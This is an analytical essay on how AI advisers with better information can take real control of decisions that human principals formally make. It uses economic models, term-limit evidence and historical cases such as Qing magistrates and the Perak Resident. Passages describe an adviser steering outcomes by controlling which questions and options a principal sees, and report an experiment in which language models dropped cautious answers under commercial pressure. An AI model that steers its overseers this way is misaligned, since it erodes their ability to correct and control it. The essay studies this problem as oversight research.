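# When Advisers Decide: Human Oversight of AI Advisers Who Know More Than Their Principals

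## What it means for an adviser to set the decision

Governments, companies and courts commonly give one person the right to make a decision and another the work of studying it. Ministers sign what civil servants have drafted, boards vote on papers that managers wrote, and judges in some places read a computed risk score before they set bail. The *principal* is the person or body with the recognised right to decide. The *adviser* informs the principal and makes recommendations but has no right to decide. AI systems now serve as advisers to some principals, and they can hold more of the record of a case than a human could read. When the principal knows much less than the adviser, the adviser may in effect make the decision that the principal signs.

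In an invented example, a regional government appoints a flood commissioner for two years. Only she may order levee repairs, open the flood gates onto farmland or tell a town to evacuate. She has no engineering training. Her adviser is an AI system that has forty years of river data, the maintenance records of every levee and pump, and her predecessors' correspondence with the mayors, farmers and contractors along the river. It writes her briefings, answers her questions and recommends what to do, but it cannot order anything.

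*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. If the commissioner signs whatever the adviser recommends, she still has all of the formal authority but very little real authority.

There is an *information asymmetry* between her and the adviser, which means that one party knows something relevant that the other does not know and cannot easily find out. She is free to read the archive, but that would take longer than her term. She lacks some general expertise, such as how water seeps through a clay bank, but she could hire an engineer from another region for that. The engineer would not know that one stretch of levee cracks in dry summers because a contractor used poor clay, or that the residents of one street refused to leave during the last evacuation. This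 is *local knowledge*, knowledge of the particular case, place or people, and most of it is in the adviser's records. Her *tenure*, the time or the number of decisions for which she holds the post, limits how much of it she can learn. Serious floods may come decades apart, so she may well leave office before any event shows whether the advice was good.

The *preference gap* is the distance between the decision the adviser prefers and the one the principal would choose with the same information. Suppose the commissioner would raise a levee by 40 centimetres if she had read and understood every record, and the adviser recommends 60. The gap is 20 centimetres. A disagreement that would disappear once she had read the files does not count towards it. For an AI system, "preference" means only that its recommendations lean steadily in one direction, which need not imply any wish or feeling. If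 there is no such lean and the adviser is competent, depending on it does her little harm, because she gets roughly the decision she would have made herself if fully informed.

### Three routes to the outcome

The adviser sets a decision when a different output from it would have led to a different decision, even though the river and the levees were the same. It can do this without recommending anything.

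One way an adviser can set the decision is by affecting which questions reach the commissioner. Thousands of sensor readings, complaints and repair requests arrive each year, and an *escalation rule* determines which of them go to her and which the system or junior staff settle. Suppose the rule refers every levee whose estimated risk of failure exceeds 1 per cent a year, and the adviser computes the estimate. A levee estimated at 0.9 per cent is not referred to her, so she never decides whether to repair it.

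The adviser can also shape the options. The principal asks what to do about a hamlet that floods every few years and receives three designs for a higher levee. She can choose freely among the three, but the list omits a plan to buy the houses and let the meadow flood, and nothing in her background would lead her to ask for it. *Agenda control* is power over which questions and options reach the principal. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for dividing research work between people and AI systems, observes that in science, too, an actor that controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it.

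In the third and most familiar route, the adviser makes a recommendation and the principal adopts it. She may have good reason to, since in Aghion and Tirole's model a poorly informed principal does best to approve the proposal because anything she picked instead might be worse. She may also defer with less reasoning, because of the adviser's reputation. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that users who see an AI system perform well in a domain may begin to defer to it, and that this can create a hierarchy no rule established. At the extreme, deference becomes *rubber-stamping*, which is approving a recommendation without forming a judgement of one's own.

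*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* treats human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. The commissioner has the legal power to do all of these, but she probably cannot inspect the evidence in a useful way, because it consists of forty years of gauge readings that the adviser would summarise for her.

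### Why a high agreement rate proves little

The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. It is easy to compute from the files, but a high rate does not prove that the adviser is in charge, because the files do not show what the commissioner would have decided without advice. Suppose she agrees with the adviser in 95 of 100 cases, each with two possible answers. If she would have chosen the adviser's answer in 90 cases on her own, the advice may have changed as few as five decisions. (It could have changed as many as fifteen, if she switched to the adviser's answer in all ten of the other cases and away from it in five of the 90.) If she would have been guessing on her own, and would have matched the adviser in 50 cases, then the advice changed at least 45 decisions.

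The two commissioners differ in *causal influence*, which is how much decisions differ from what they would have been without the advice. Estimating it requires observing or reconstructing the decision without advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two methods. Where a study recorded each person's first decision before showing the recommendation, the analysis counts how often people who had disagreed with the recommendation switched to it. Where a study did not, the analysis uses a control group that saw no advice. The share of that group who disagreed with the recommendation is the most the advice could have changed, and the analysis estimates what fraction of that disagreement the advice removed. On this measure, the advice changed the first commissioner's decision in 5 of the 10 cases where it could have (50%), and the second's in 45 of 50 (90%).

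*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision already matches the advice, we can't tell whether they relied on the AI system or simply thought the same. For the commissioner who starts from 90 matches, that leaves ten informative cases in a hundred. Advice that matches her inclinations will change few of her decisions, even if she depends on it completely. She might agree with the adviser 90 times on her own and still have signed the opposite recommendations if the adviser had made them. A later version of the adviser with a different lean could therefore change many of her decisions, and her past record would not show that risk.

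Neither measurement shows whether she departs from the advice at the right moments. An *override* is a decision by the principal that departs from the recommendation, and the *quality of overrides* is how often those decisions turn out better than the recommendation would have. The commissioner's agreement rate is 95 per cent whether four of her five overrides were right or only one, but in the first case she is adding something the adviser lacks, and in the second the region would have done better without her intervention. Research on how people use AI advice has moved towards this kind of question. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and excluded several that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so they are weak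 evidence about experienced officials, though perhaps fair evidence about a commissioner in her first month.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced all three measurements for one real office. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrest cases in which a judge had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A fixed formula made a recommendation based on the arrestee's criminal history and age, and the researchers randomised whether the judge saw it. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and about 70 per cent when the judge did not. The influence was therefore 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0), a little under a fifth of the roughly 30 per cent of cases in which the judge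 differed from the formula without seeing its recommendation. The judge's error rate did not change. The formula alone would have made more errors than the judge who saw it, at least in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Since the two differ only where the judge overrode the formula, the overrides must have removed more errors than they added.

Two difficulties in that trial would be worse for a flood commissioner. First, when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody learns what the arrestee would have done if released without it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only bound the performance of the formula alone, not compute it. A commissioner who reinforces a levee likewise never learns whether it would have held without the work, and one who leaves it alone learns only if there is a flood. Second, the judge without the score still had the facts of the case and the training to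 assess them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the human has an internal model good enough to produce her own prediction. An untrained commissioner may have none, and because the adviser holds the records, removing it would also remove her access to the facts. Withholding only the recommendation, as in Dane County, would leave the adviser's control over her questions and options in place, so the trial would not measure the effect of that control.

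### Where the question comes from

Max Weber, the German sociologist, described the commissioner's position early in the twentieth century. In his chapter on bureaucracy, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, he wrote that the political master always stands before the trained official "in the position of a dilettante facing the expert". He thought this applied whether the master was a monarch, an elected president, a parliament or the people voting in referendums. He wrote that officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret, and that they prefer a parliament that is poorly informed and hence powerless. He gave the example of Frederick the Great, whose decrees abolishing serfdom came to nothing because officials ignored them as a dilettante's passing ideas.

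Weber argued that being needed is not enough to give someone power, since otherwise slaves would have held power in every economy that depended on their labour. He also thought that a constitutional king could often control his experts better than an absolute king could, because public criticism gave the constitutional king a second source of information. An adviser's power therefore depends on what else the principal can consult as well as on how much the adviser knows.

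Economists later turned the observation into models. Aghion and Tirole credit Weber and, like him, explain the split between formal and real authority mainly by unequal information. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) added AI to that framework in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which they describe as the first paper to focus explicitly on how the problems of controlling humans and controlling AI interact. In their model, a principal gives the final say to either a human employee or an AI system. In the flood region, the commissioner would choose whether her district engineer or the AI system decides on repairs. The AI system finds the principal's best option with a fixed probability. The employee finds his own favourite option with a probability that depends on how hard he works, and he dislikes effort.

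A numerical example shows how an AI system can change the employee's effort. Suppose the employee's favourite option is worth 90 per cent as much to the principal as her own best one, and his cost of effort rises with its square. With no AI system, he works at full effort and the principal gets 0.90 of the best possible result. If a system that finds her best option 40 per cent of the time is given the final say, the employee's work matters only when the system fails, so he cuts his effort to 0.6 of the full level. The principal then gets 0.4 from the system plus 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 from the employee, or about 0.72, which is less than she got without the system. The system would have to succeed about 89 per cent of the time to bring her back to 0.90. If the employee keeps the final say, and the system's choice is worth half as much to him as his own, his effort falls only to 0.8 and the principal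 gets 0.80.

Athey and colleagues call this slackening the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". They conclude that a principal who needs human effort may rationally choose a less reliable AI system than she could have, or even one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that he works to pre-empt them. This recommendation is odd, and it assumes that people respond to incentives this finely. The broader result, that better advice can leave the people around it knowing less, needs much weaker assumptions. Later work has also considered who should receive the advice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes firms in which the worker doing the task may act on an AI system's output from firms that send the output to a supervisor.

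### What changes when the adviser is an AI system

In the basic model of Athey and colleagues, the AI system picks what the principal would want, and the human employee has the conflict of interest. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) addresses the opposite concern, that the AI system's goals may conflict with the principal's. A vendor trains the system towards goals the vendor chose, and the organisation that deploys it can adjust the instructions but not the training. Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercially attractive one, and then added pressure towards the commercial option, for instance by saying that the firm faced bankruptcy. Where a model had favoured the cautious option before the pressure was added, Park counted how often the pressure reversed its majority answer. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed in 67 per cent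 of these tests before its vendor's final training and in 9 per cent after it. A small OpenAI model reversed in 25 per cent and a small Anthropic model in under 2 per cent.

Refusing to reverse may be the right answer when the question is whether to keep a contaminated food line running. Park also deliberately kept the prompts short, so the figures do not show how the models would respond to a full file of evidence. The comparison of the same model before and after training is harder to dismiss. It indicates that much of the lean comes from training, which the official relying on the model does not control. A commissioner can brief a human adviser on her priorities or replace him with someone who shares them. She can brief a commercial AI system only within limits, and replacing it means changing vendors.

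Scale also matters, because a single AI system can advise thousands of principals at once. A human adviser who always recommends levees 20 centimetres too high affects one region, but if the AI system has the same bias, every region it serves will overbuild. Regions would usually check the advice against what their neighbours do, but that fails when the neighbours have the same adviser.

An AI system may also stay in place longer than any officeholder. Weber noticed that permanent advisory councils, such as the Roman Senate and the Venetian Council, often took over actual power from rulers who came and went. The commissioner's successor will arrive knowing as little as she did, but the adviser will have two more years of records, including records of how she decided. But a vendor can replace the model without changing the interface. The records and the habit of deferring to the adviser then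 carry over while the adviser's preferences change, possibly in the middle of a term and without the commissioner noticing.

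## How limited attention and short tenure move control to the adviser

The flood commissioner has two years in office and must decide how much of that time to spend reading the river's records. Reading them takes time from her other work, and her office loses whatever she has learned when she leaves. Aghion and Tirole modelled a similar choice for a manager with a subordinate. Their model has no term of office, but one is easy to add, and the extended version predicts that a principal who will leave soon learns less, so the adviser decides more. The best evidence on that prediction comes from American state legislatures, several of which began limiting their members' terms in the 1990s.

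### How much a principal chooses to know

The model has a principal, an adviser and at least three possible projects, which look the same until somebody studies them. For the commissioner, the projects could be different ways of protecting one town. The principal's best project is worth B to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth b to him. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and some projects are bad enough that neither would pick one at random.

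Both then study the projects. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The adviser has probability e of learning the same. Either can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

If the principal is informed, she picks her best project and gets B, whatever the adviser thinks. If only the adviser is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. On average the proposal is worth αB to her, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite serves her. In the simplest version, his favourite is also her best project with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

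Leaving aside the effort of studying, the principal expects EB + (1 − E)eαB from each decision. The adviser's proposal determines the decision when he is informed and she is not. The probability of this, (1 − E)e, measures his real authority. Being informed gets her B instead of the αeB she would average by relying on him, a gain of (1 − αe)B. She studies until the effort of raising E further would outweigh that gain.

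She therefore studies less when the stakes are low, when the adviser knows a lot, and when their interests are close. She has the least reason to check a knowledgeable adviser who shares her aims, which is the kind of adviser she would want.

The adviser studies less as her effort, E, rises, because his work pays off for him only when she is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why a manager may do better by staying somewhat ignorant, since a subordinate who expects her to overrule him will stop looking for projects. This reason for staying ignorant mostly disappears when the adviser is an AI system that already holds the levee records, because the system has the same information whether or not the commissioner studies the levees. The reason still applies to her district engineers, who may work less for the reasons Athey and colleagues gave.

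The model makes the strong assumption that an uninformed principal always accepts, which holds because the adviser's favourite never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Suppose instead that she loses L when his favourite is not her best project. With α = 0.8 and B = 1, accepting is worth 0.8 − 0.2L, so she should refuse if L is more than 4. The loss from opening the flood gates by mistake could easily be that large, because farms would be put under water. Aghion and Tirole note that if the principal can verify what the adviser tells her, she can withhold approval until he has shown that the proposal is not disastrous. This gives her some control even if she knows nothing else about the case.

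### Overload and urgency

A principal usually has to divide her attention among many matters. Aghion and Tirole represent this by making the cost of study depend on her total effort across all her subordinates. Take α = 0.8, e = 0.9 and B = 1, and suppose the marginal cost of attention rises in proportion to the total. If a commissioner responsible for one district would choose E = 0.7, a commissioner responsible for seven identical districts would choose E = 0.1 in each. The adviser's real authority in a district rises from 0.27 to 0.81, although neither the adviser nor the commissioner is any less able.

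Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm should always give its managers somewhat more to supervise than they can handle. Subordinates take more initiative because they believe an overloaded manager won't interfere, whereas they would not believe a manager who merely promised to stay away. This benefit depends on subordinates responding to being left alone. If an AI system's knowledge does not depend on how closely the commissioner checks it, overloading her reduces her control and gains her nothing from the system.

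Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the adviser makes a proposal, and the principal can start the project at once or delay it while she investigates. Suppose the AI system proposes a temporary barrier that is useful only until the wet season ends. With α = 0.8, the commissioner loses 0.8 of a day's full benefit by delaying a day. If a day of study gives her a one in ten chance of finding the best design, and that design adds 0.2 of a day's full benefit for each remaining day, the expected gain from studying is 0.02 times the number of days left. She should investigate only if more than 40 days remain. With α = 0.95 the threshold is 190 days, so in a 90-day season she would sign immediately.

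This gives an adviser some reason to submit proposals late. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the principal might treat lateness as a warning, because an adviser whose proposal served her well would have had no reason to wait. They did not formally model the adviser's choice of when to submit.

### Adding a term of office

Some of what the commissioner learns about a river, such as how its levees fail, helps her with every later decision, so its value depends on how many decisions she has left. The following extension, which is not in Aghion and Tirole's paper, illustrates this by treating learning as a single effort, made at the start of the term, that raises E for every decision afterwards.

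With B = 1, α = 0.8 and e = 0.9 as before, a commissioner who does not invest in learning is informed in 20 per cent of cases and expects 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.776 from each decision. If she does invest, she is informed in 70 per cent of cases and expects 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.916, a gain of 0.14 per decision. If the investment is 5 in the same units, she needs 36 decisions to recover it.

A commissioner who will make 20 decisions would gain 2.8 from learning but give up 5 to do it, so she is better off not learning. The adviser's real authority is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With a commissioner who expects to make 50 decisions and does learn, it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

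In general, the number of decisions needed to break even is the cost of learning divided by the product of the increase in E and (1 − αe)B. The table shows how this number changes.

| Change from the base case | Gain per decision | Decisions needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0.8, e = 0.9, cost 5) | 0.14 | 36 |
| Stakes twice as high (B = 2) | 0.28 | 18 |
| Better adviser (α = 0.95, e = 1) | 0.025 | 200 |
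| A mismatched proposal costs her 3 instead of nothing | 0.41 | 13 |
| Cost of learning falls to 2 | 0.14 | 15 |

The better adviser raises the break-even point from 36 decisions to 200, which is more than most officeholders will make on one subject. She loses little on average by depending on it, because its proposals suit her 95 per cent of the time. But she chose her level of knowledge assuming that α is 0.95, which becomes a problem if α falls without her noticing, as it might after a vendor's update. Aghion and Tirole's model cannot represent this case, because its principal always knows α.

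If a mismatched proposal would do real damage, however, even a commissioner with only 20 decisions ahead of her should learn. Short tenure therefore transfers the most control to the adviser in routine matters, where a poor recommendation wastes money and nobody notices.

The commissioner who declines to learn makes the right choice for her own term, but the region may still lose. Over 100 decisions, five successive commissioners who never learn produce 77.6. One commissioner who served throughout and learned once would produce 86.6, which is 91.6 minus 5 for the effort of learning. If the region forced all five to learn, subtracting that effort five times would leave 66.6. Compulsory training would therefore make things worse unless learning took much less effort. A good handover might reduce the effort enough. If notes from her predecessor cut it from 5 to 2.5, a commissioner with 20 decisions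 would gain slightly by reading them.

An AI adviser might make learning easier still, since it can answer questions at any hour and explain seepage to a beginner. This is the best reason to doubt that AI advice must leave principals more dependent. But the principal would then rely on the adviser for the knowledge she needs to check it, and a biased adviser may distort what it teaches. Aghion and Tirole also ask when a self-interested subordinate would help his superior learn. If she is informed, she chooses her own best project, which is worth a fraction β of b to him. If she is not, he gets his favourite with probability e. So he gains from teaching her only if β is greater than e. For an adviser who knows nearly everything about the case, e is close to 1, so he would gain only if he were almost indifferent between her choice and his own.

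### Why vigilance costs more when the adviser is reliable

In the model, the principal bears the consequences of her decision. Many people who check AI output don't bear the consequences of theirs, so their employer has to give them a reason to check. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who conclude that motivating people to look for errors becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

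Suppose an employer pays a reviewer whenever the final answer is correct, and careful review takes effort worth $2 per case. If the AI system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a reviewer who does nothing still gets paid 90 per cent of the time. Careful review that catches every error raises that to 100 per cent, so it is worth the effort only if the payment is at least $20. If the system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, the payment must be at least $200. The employer pays this for every correct case, including the great majority where the reviewer changed nothing. A bonus for each error found would cost much less on average, but somebody would have to establish which corrections were right.

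The Wharton summary lists several ways an organisation might respond. For example, it could use the system without human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues used a different argument to reach a recommendation similar to the second option. The summary also suggests a less wasteful option, which is to use systems with predictable weak points so that people know where to look.

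Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect in a model of investment projects, where better AI can raise workers' pay. When AI improves, a project is more likely to succeed even if its worker makes no effort, so the firm has to pay more to make effort worthwhile.

Both mechanisms make checking less likely as the adviser improves, but they call for different remedies. The commissioner in the extended model has too few decisions left to justify learning, so a longer term would help her. It would not help the reviewer, who may stay in the job for thirty years and still have no reason to look closely at case number 4,000. A commissioner whose career does not depend on the levees has both problems.

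Some experimental evidence supports the prediction about effort. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people worked less when they saw a confident AI prediction. It also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information. A person who stops studying the case but trusts her own impression may therefore still overrule the system more than she should. Aghion and Tirole's principal cannot make this mistake, because she either knows everything about the projects or knows that she knows nothing, while an official who has read a third of the file fits neither case.

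### Term limits in American state legislatures

The tenure prediction can be tested in American states, a number of which limited how long legislators could serve, by popular vote from 1990, while the governors' staffs and state agencies that supplied much of the legislators' information kept their career officials. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that fifteen states had such limits, most commonly eight years per chamber and as short as six. In the Michigan lower house, 60 per cent of the members elected in 1998 were new.

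The broadest evidence comes from a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states, reported in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006). The survey found that term limits had almost no effect on what kind of person won office, which suggests that term-limited legislators differ from others mainly in how long they can stay. It also found that governors and the bureaucracy had more power over legislation under term limits, while party leaders and committee chairs had less.

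The survey measures perceived influence and compares states at one point in time. States that adopted limits may have had stronger governors to begin with. Legislators may also have described their institution as weak because they had just been through a campaign about its weakness.

How much a legislature changes the governor's budget is a measure of its influence that does not depend on anyone's impressions. The governor proposes the budget and the legislature has the formal authority to change it, so a legislature that knows less would be expected to make smaller changes. Kousser (2025), in *Legislatures Under Stress*, compares how much legislatures altered the governor's request before and after term limits.

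| State | Change to governor's request, earlier period | Later period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 16.2% | 6.7% | down 9.5 points |
| Colorado | 10.3% | 2.1% | down 8.2 points |
| Maine | 26.5% | 19.2% | down 7.3 points |
| Oregon | 6.1% | 4.0% | down 2.1 points |
| New Mexico (no term limits) | 2.1% | 5.1% | up 3.0 points |
| Illinois (no term limits) | 3.5% | 6.0% | up 2.5 points |

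In the four states with term limits, the simple average share of the governor's request that legislatures changed fell from 14.8 to 8.0 per cent. In the two states without them, it rose from 2.8 to about 5.6 per cent. The contrast makes it less likely that legislatures everywhere were becoming more passive. But there are only six states, and the two groups started from very different levels. Even after the fall, the term-limited legislatures changed more of the request, on average, than the other two did.

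The fall was also uneven within states. California's legislature changed 26.8 per cent of the health care request before term limits and 3.6 per cent afterwards, but its changes to higher education stayed near 10 per cent. In Maine, changes to higher education fell from 22.8 to 4.8 per cent, while changes to health care rose slightly. If inexperience alone explained the results, one would expect changes to the more technical subject to fall most in both states.

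A smaller change to the budget is in effect a higher agreement rate, and it is weak evidence for the same reason. The governor may have started to ask for what legislators wanted. Legislators may also have gone along for the sake of their careers. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits*, a digest of articles on the subject, mentions that many of them hoped for senior state jobs after their short time in the legislature. A legislator who wants a post from the governor has a motive to leave his budget alone, however well she understands it. Legislators in their last term also can't seek re-election, which may reduce their effort of every kind.

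Studies of how legislators inform themselves come closer to the mechanism in the model. In *Adapting to Term Limits*, Cain and Kousser (2004) examined California's bill histories, votes and budget figures and found that committees screened out fewer bills after term limits took effect. PPIC, the Californian policy institute that published the study, reported that oversight of the executive had declined significantly, although new legislators were learning faster than their predecessors had. Members responded to short tenure by learning quickly but still did less checking, perhaps because the most knowledgeable members kept leaving.

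Hardwick (2024), in *Limiting More Than Terms?*, surveyed officials instead. In 2016 she sent a survey to 793 heads of state agencies and received 110 complete answers, 36 per cent of them from states with term limits. She expected legislators with short terms to ask officials for information more often, because they had more gaps in their knowledge, and officials to ask legislators less often. General contact was about the same with and without term limits, but information-seeking was significantly lower with them. This fits better with the idea that people with little time left do not invest in knowledge than with the idea that ignorance makes them ask more questions. With only 110 respondents spread over 43 states, the evidence is suggestive at most.

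Hardwick also reviews earlier work with similar results. After term limits, fewer Michigan legislators considered overseeing agencies their responsibility, and California's legislature requested fewer audits and less information. Another study found that agencies requested a larger share of the bills in states where legislators had short terms or few resources. That last finding concerns who puts questions on the agenda, which the model leaves out.

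### Evidence against the tenure claim

The Wilson Quarterly digest reports little evidence that lobbyists and legislative staff gained the upper hand under term limits, though they should have gained as much as governors did if inexperienced principals simply deferred to whoever knew more. Staff turnover was often as high as turnover among members, so staff had no great advantage in experience. Lobbyists had to introduce themselves to a new and sceptical group every few years. Niemi and Rulison likewise write that new legislators relied on lobbyists more for information, but that term limits also broke up long relationships between particular interests and powerful veterans.

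Long tenure can therefore make a principal better informed but also let an adviser capture her. In the model's terms, time in office raises E, but it may also shift the principal's aims towards those of the people she deals with every day. Voters who supported term limits were mostly worried about that shift.

Niemi and Rulison also found no clear evidence that term-limited legislatures produced different or worse policies, even though the process became more chaotic. This may be because α was already high, so legislators who deferred to agencies got roughly the laws they would have written themselves. It may also be that the quality of laws is too hard to measure for a difference to show.

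Tenure and resources can affect oversight differently. *Legislative Policy Making in the American States* reports research finding that better pay and staff increase a legislature's influence over agencies, while careerism among members may reduce it, because members who want to stay in office focus on getting re-elected. A legislator with thirty years ahead of her has more reason to learn about the agencies but may have less time to do it. States responded to term limits partly by adding resources. Niemi and Rulison found that states expanded training for new members and that legislators tended to hire more experienced staff, which reduced the effects of term limits without removing them.

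The agencies' advantage seems to have come from staying longer than everyone else as well as from knowing more. A former legislator turned lobbyist, quoted in the Wilson Quarterly digest, said he often went directly to agency heads because they "can outwait and outlast anyone".

### Ministers, governors and permanent officials

The flood commissioner decides alone, so she is more like a minister than a legislature, whose members share the work. Ministers in many governments change posts every few years and rely on permanent officials. Hugh Heclo's *A Government of Strangers* (1977) found a similar pattern in Washington, where about half of the top political appointees could expect to stay in their jobs for less than two years, while career officials stayed much longer. Heclo worked largely from interviews, so his book is a better guide to how appointees and officials dealt with each other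 than to how often the officials got their way.

Niemi and Rulison suggest that findings about legislatures may apply less strongly to executives. Governors and mayors usually work full time, have their own large staff and arrive with more political experience than a new legislator. They may also learn faster. An appointed commissioner would have some of these advantages, but probably not the political experience.

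Short tenure can also change how officials treat the principal, regardless of how much she knows. Miller and Butler ran a survey experiment with state bureaucrats in nine American states. The bureaucrats reported that they would put in less effort for a governor barred from running again, and give less weight to that governor's preferences, than they would for one who was starting a term or seeking re-election. The effects were modest, and officials might treat a real governor differently from how they say they would in a survey.

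People have a habit of waiting out their superiors, but there is no obvious reason for an AI system's recommendations to get worse as the commissioner's term runs out. In this respect, an AI adviser is probably better than a human adviser for a principal with a short term. The officials who supply its data and carry out its proposals could still slow down.

### Magistrates and clerks in Qing China

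The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, deliberately appointed local rulers who did not know the place. A county magistrate collected taxes, judged lawsuits and kept order in a county that could have hundreds of thousands of people. The "rule of avoidance" barred him from serving in his home province, and the government often moved magistrates within a few years. Some could not understand the local dialect, and many had qualified by passing examinations in the Confucian classics, which taught them little about tax registers.

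The clerks in his office were local people. They kept the land registers and case files, drafted documents and knew which families had been quietly underpaying. Ch'ü T'ung-tsu's *Local Government in China under the Ch'ing* (1962), the classic study of the system, describes how they lived on fees collected from the public because the government paid them no salary. The principals obeyed their term limit, but the clerks who advised them evaded their own legal limit of five years by changing their names or passing the post to a relative.

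This is close to the case in the extended model where learning is not worth the effort. The magistrate had few years in office, learning the work was very difficult, and the clerks already knew the answers. In the seventeenth century, the scholar Gu Yanwu complained that clerks had become a hereditary power while officials came and went. He proposed appointing magistrates who knew the region's customs and letting those who did well stay for life.

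The emperors had a reason to refuse, since a magistrate who served among his own relatives for decades would know the county well but might run it for their benefit. The rule of avoidance made the magistrate more loyal to the throne but also more dependent on his clerks. That may have been a reasonable trade-off for the emperor, the magistrate's own principal, because clerks who skimmed fees threatened the dynasty less than governors with a local following would have.

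Magistrates partly remedied this by hiring private secretaries, who were specialists in law or taxation from outside the county. They paid the secretaries personally and often took them along to the next post. A legal secretary could notice that a clerk's draft cited the wrong statute. He was much less able to notice that the clerk had left out a witness, because that took local knowledge, which the clerks still held.

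It is uncertain how much the clerks controlled, because most of the complaints came from officials, who had an interest in blaming someone else for extortion and delay. In *Talons and Teeth* (2000), Bradly Reed studied the clerks through their own papers, which survive in the archive of Ba county, Sichuan. He found that they had rules about fees and appointments and brought their disputes to the magistrate to settle. This suggests that a magistrate who knew little about the land registers could still control his clerks' careers. A principal who cannot judge a piece of advice may be able to judge between rival advisers who each want something from her.

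### Outsiders on short terms who did govern

Some medieval Italian cities used ignorance and short tenure as safeguards, apparently with success. From the late twelfth century, many hired a *podestà*, a chief magistrate from another city, usually for a year or less. Genoa appointed one in 1194, after repeated fighting between its leading families. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued that the arrangement reduced the fighting because the podestà had no family in the city and commanded enough force to deter any one faction from attacking another.

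Several features of the podestà's job helped protect him from the control by Genoese advisers that the extended model predicts. He brought his own judges and guards, so he did not depend on local staff as a Qing magistrate did. The city restricted his social contact with its citizens, and he faced an examination of his conduct before he could leave. The work also suited an outsider, because judging disputes and keeping rival families apart took legal training and impartiality more than local knowledge. Each family also had a strong incentive to tell him what the others were hiding.

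The flood commissioner would be better off if she arrived with her own engineer and if the towns along the river competed to correct what the adviser told her, but she would still lack the forty years of gauge readings.

### Residents in the Malay states

British rule in the Malay states began with an adviser who took control without knowing more than the ruler. In January 1874, British officials and a group of Malay chiefs signed the Pangkor Engagement, which recognised Raja Abdullah as Sultan of Perak and required him to accept a British Resident "whose advice must be asked and acted upon" in all matters except Malay religion and custom. Another clause put revenue collection under the Resident's advice.

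The Sultan therefore remained ruler in name, but he had agreed in advance to adopt every recommendation. The first Resident, J. W. W. Birch, understood Perak much less well than Abdullah did. He moved quickly to take over tax collection from the chiefs and opposed the local practice of debt bondage. In November 1875 a group of Malays killed him with the support of some chiefs. The British sent troops and later exiled Abdullah to the Seychelles.

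Aghion and Tirole's formula gives the wrong answer here. Because the principal was well informed, E is high and (1 − E)e is close to zero, which implies that the adviser had almost no real authority. But the formula assumes that an informed principal is free to overrule the adviser, and Abdullah could not refuse advice without breaking the agreement that had made him Sultan, which was backed by British force. Training him or lengthening his reign would therefore not have reduced the adviser's authority.

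A Resident's knowledge of the state did affect how well the arrangement worked. Hugh Low, who became Resident of Perak in 1877, spoke Malay, consulted the chiefs and gave several of them seats on a new State Council and a share of the revenue. In 1878 the colonial government reminded its Residents that they were advisers, not rulers, but they continued to run the administration. Low's better knowledge of Perak made British control more stable without returning any of it to the Sultan.

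An AI adviser's principal could be bound in a similar but milder way. Even a commissioner who had read the whole archive would usually approve the system's levee recommendations if the region's insurer refused to cover any decision that departed from them, or if every override required a written defence to a hostile committee.

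## What a biased adviser says, and why a principal may still defer

A commissioner who has no time to check a recommendation can still discount it if she knows which way her adviser leans. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much she can learn that way. It studies *cheap talk*, the economists' term for advice that the listener cannot verify and that affects the adviser only through the decision that follows. The adviser chooses each message for its effect on that decision. For now, the adviser is a human engineer who knows the river well and favours higher levees than the commissioner does.

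### Why she cannot believe exact figures

Let θ be the amount the levees need this year, as a share of the most they could need. If the most is €100 million, θ = 0.3 means €30 million. The engineer knows θ, but the commissioner knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The commissioner wants to spend exactly θ, and the engineer wants her to spend θ + b, where b is the preference gap, which they both know. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between actual and preferred spending, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The engineer sends one message, and then the commissioner decides how much to spend.

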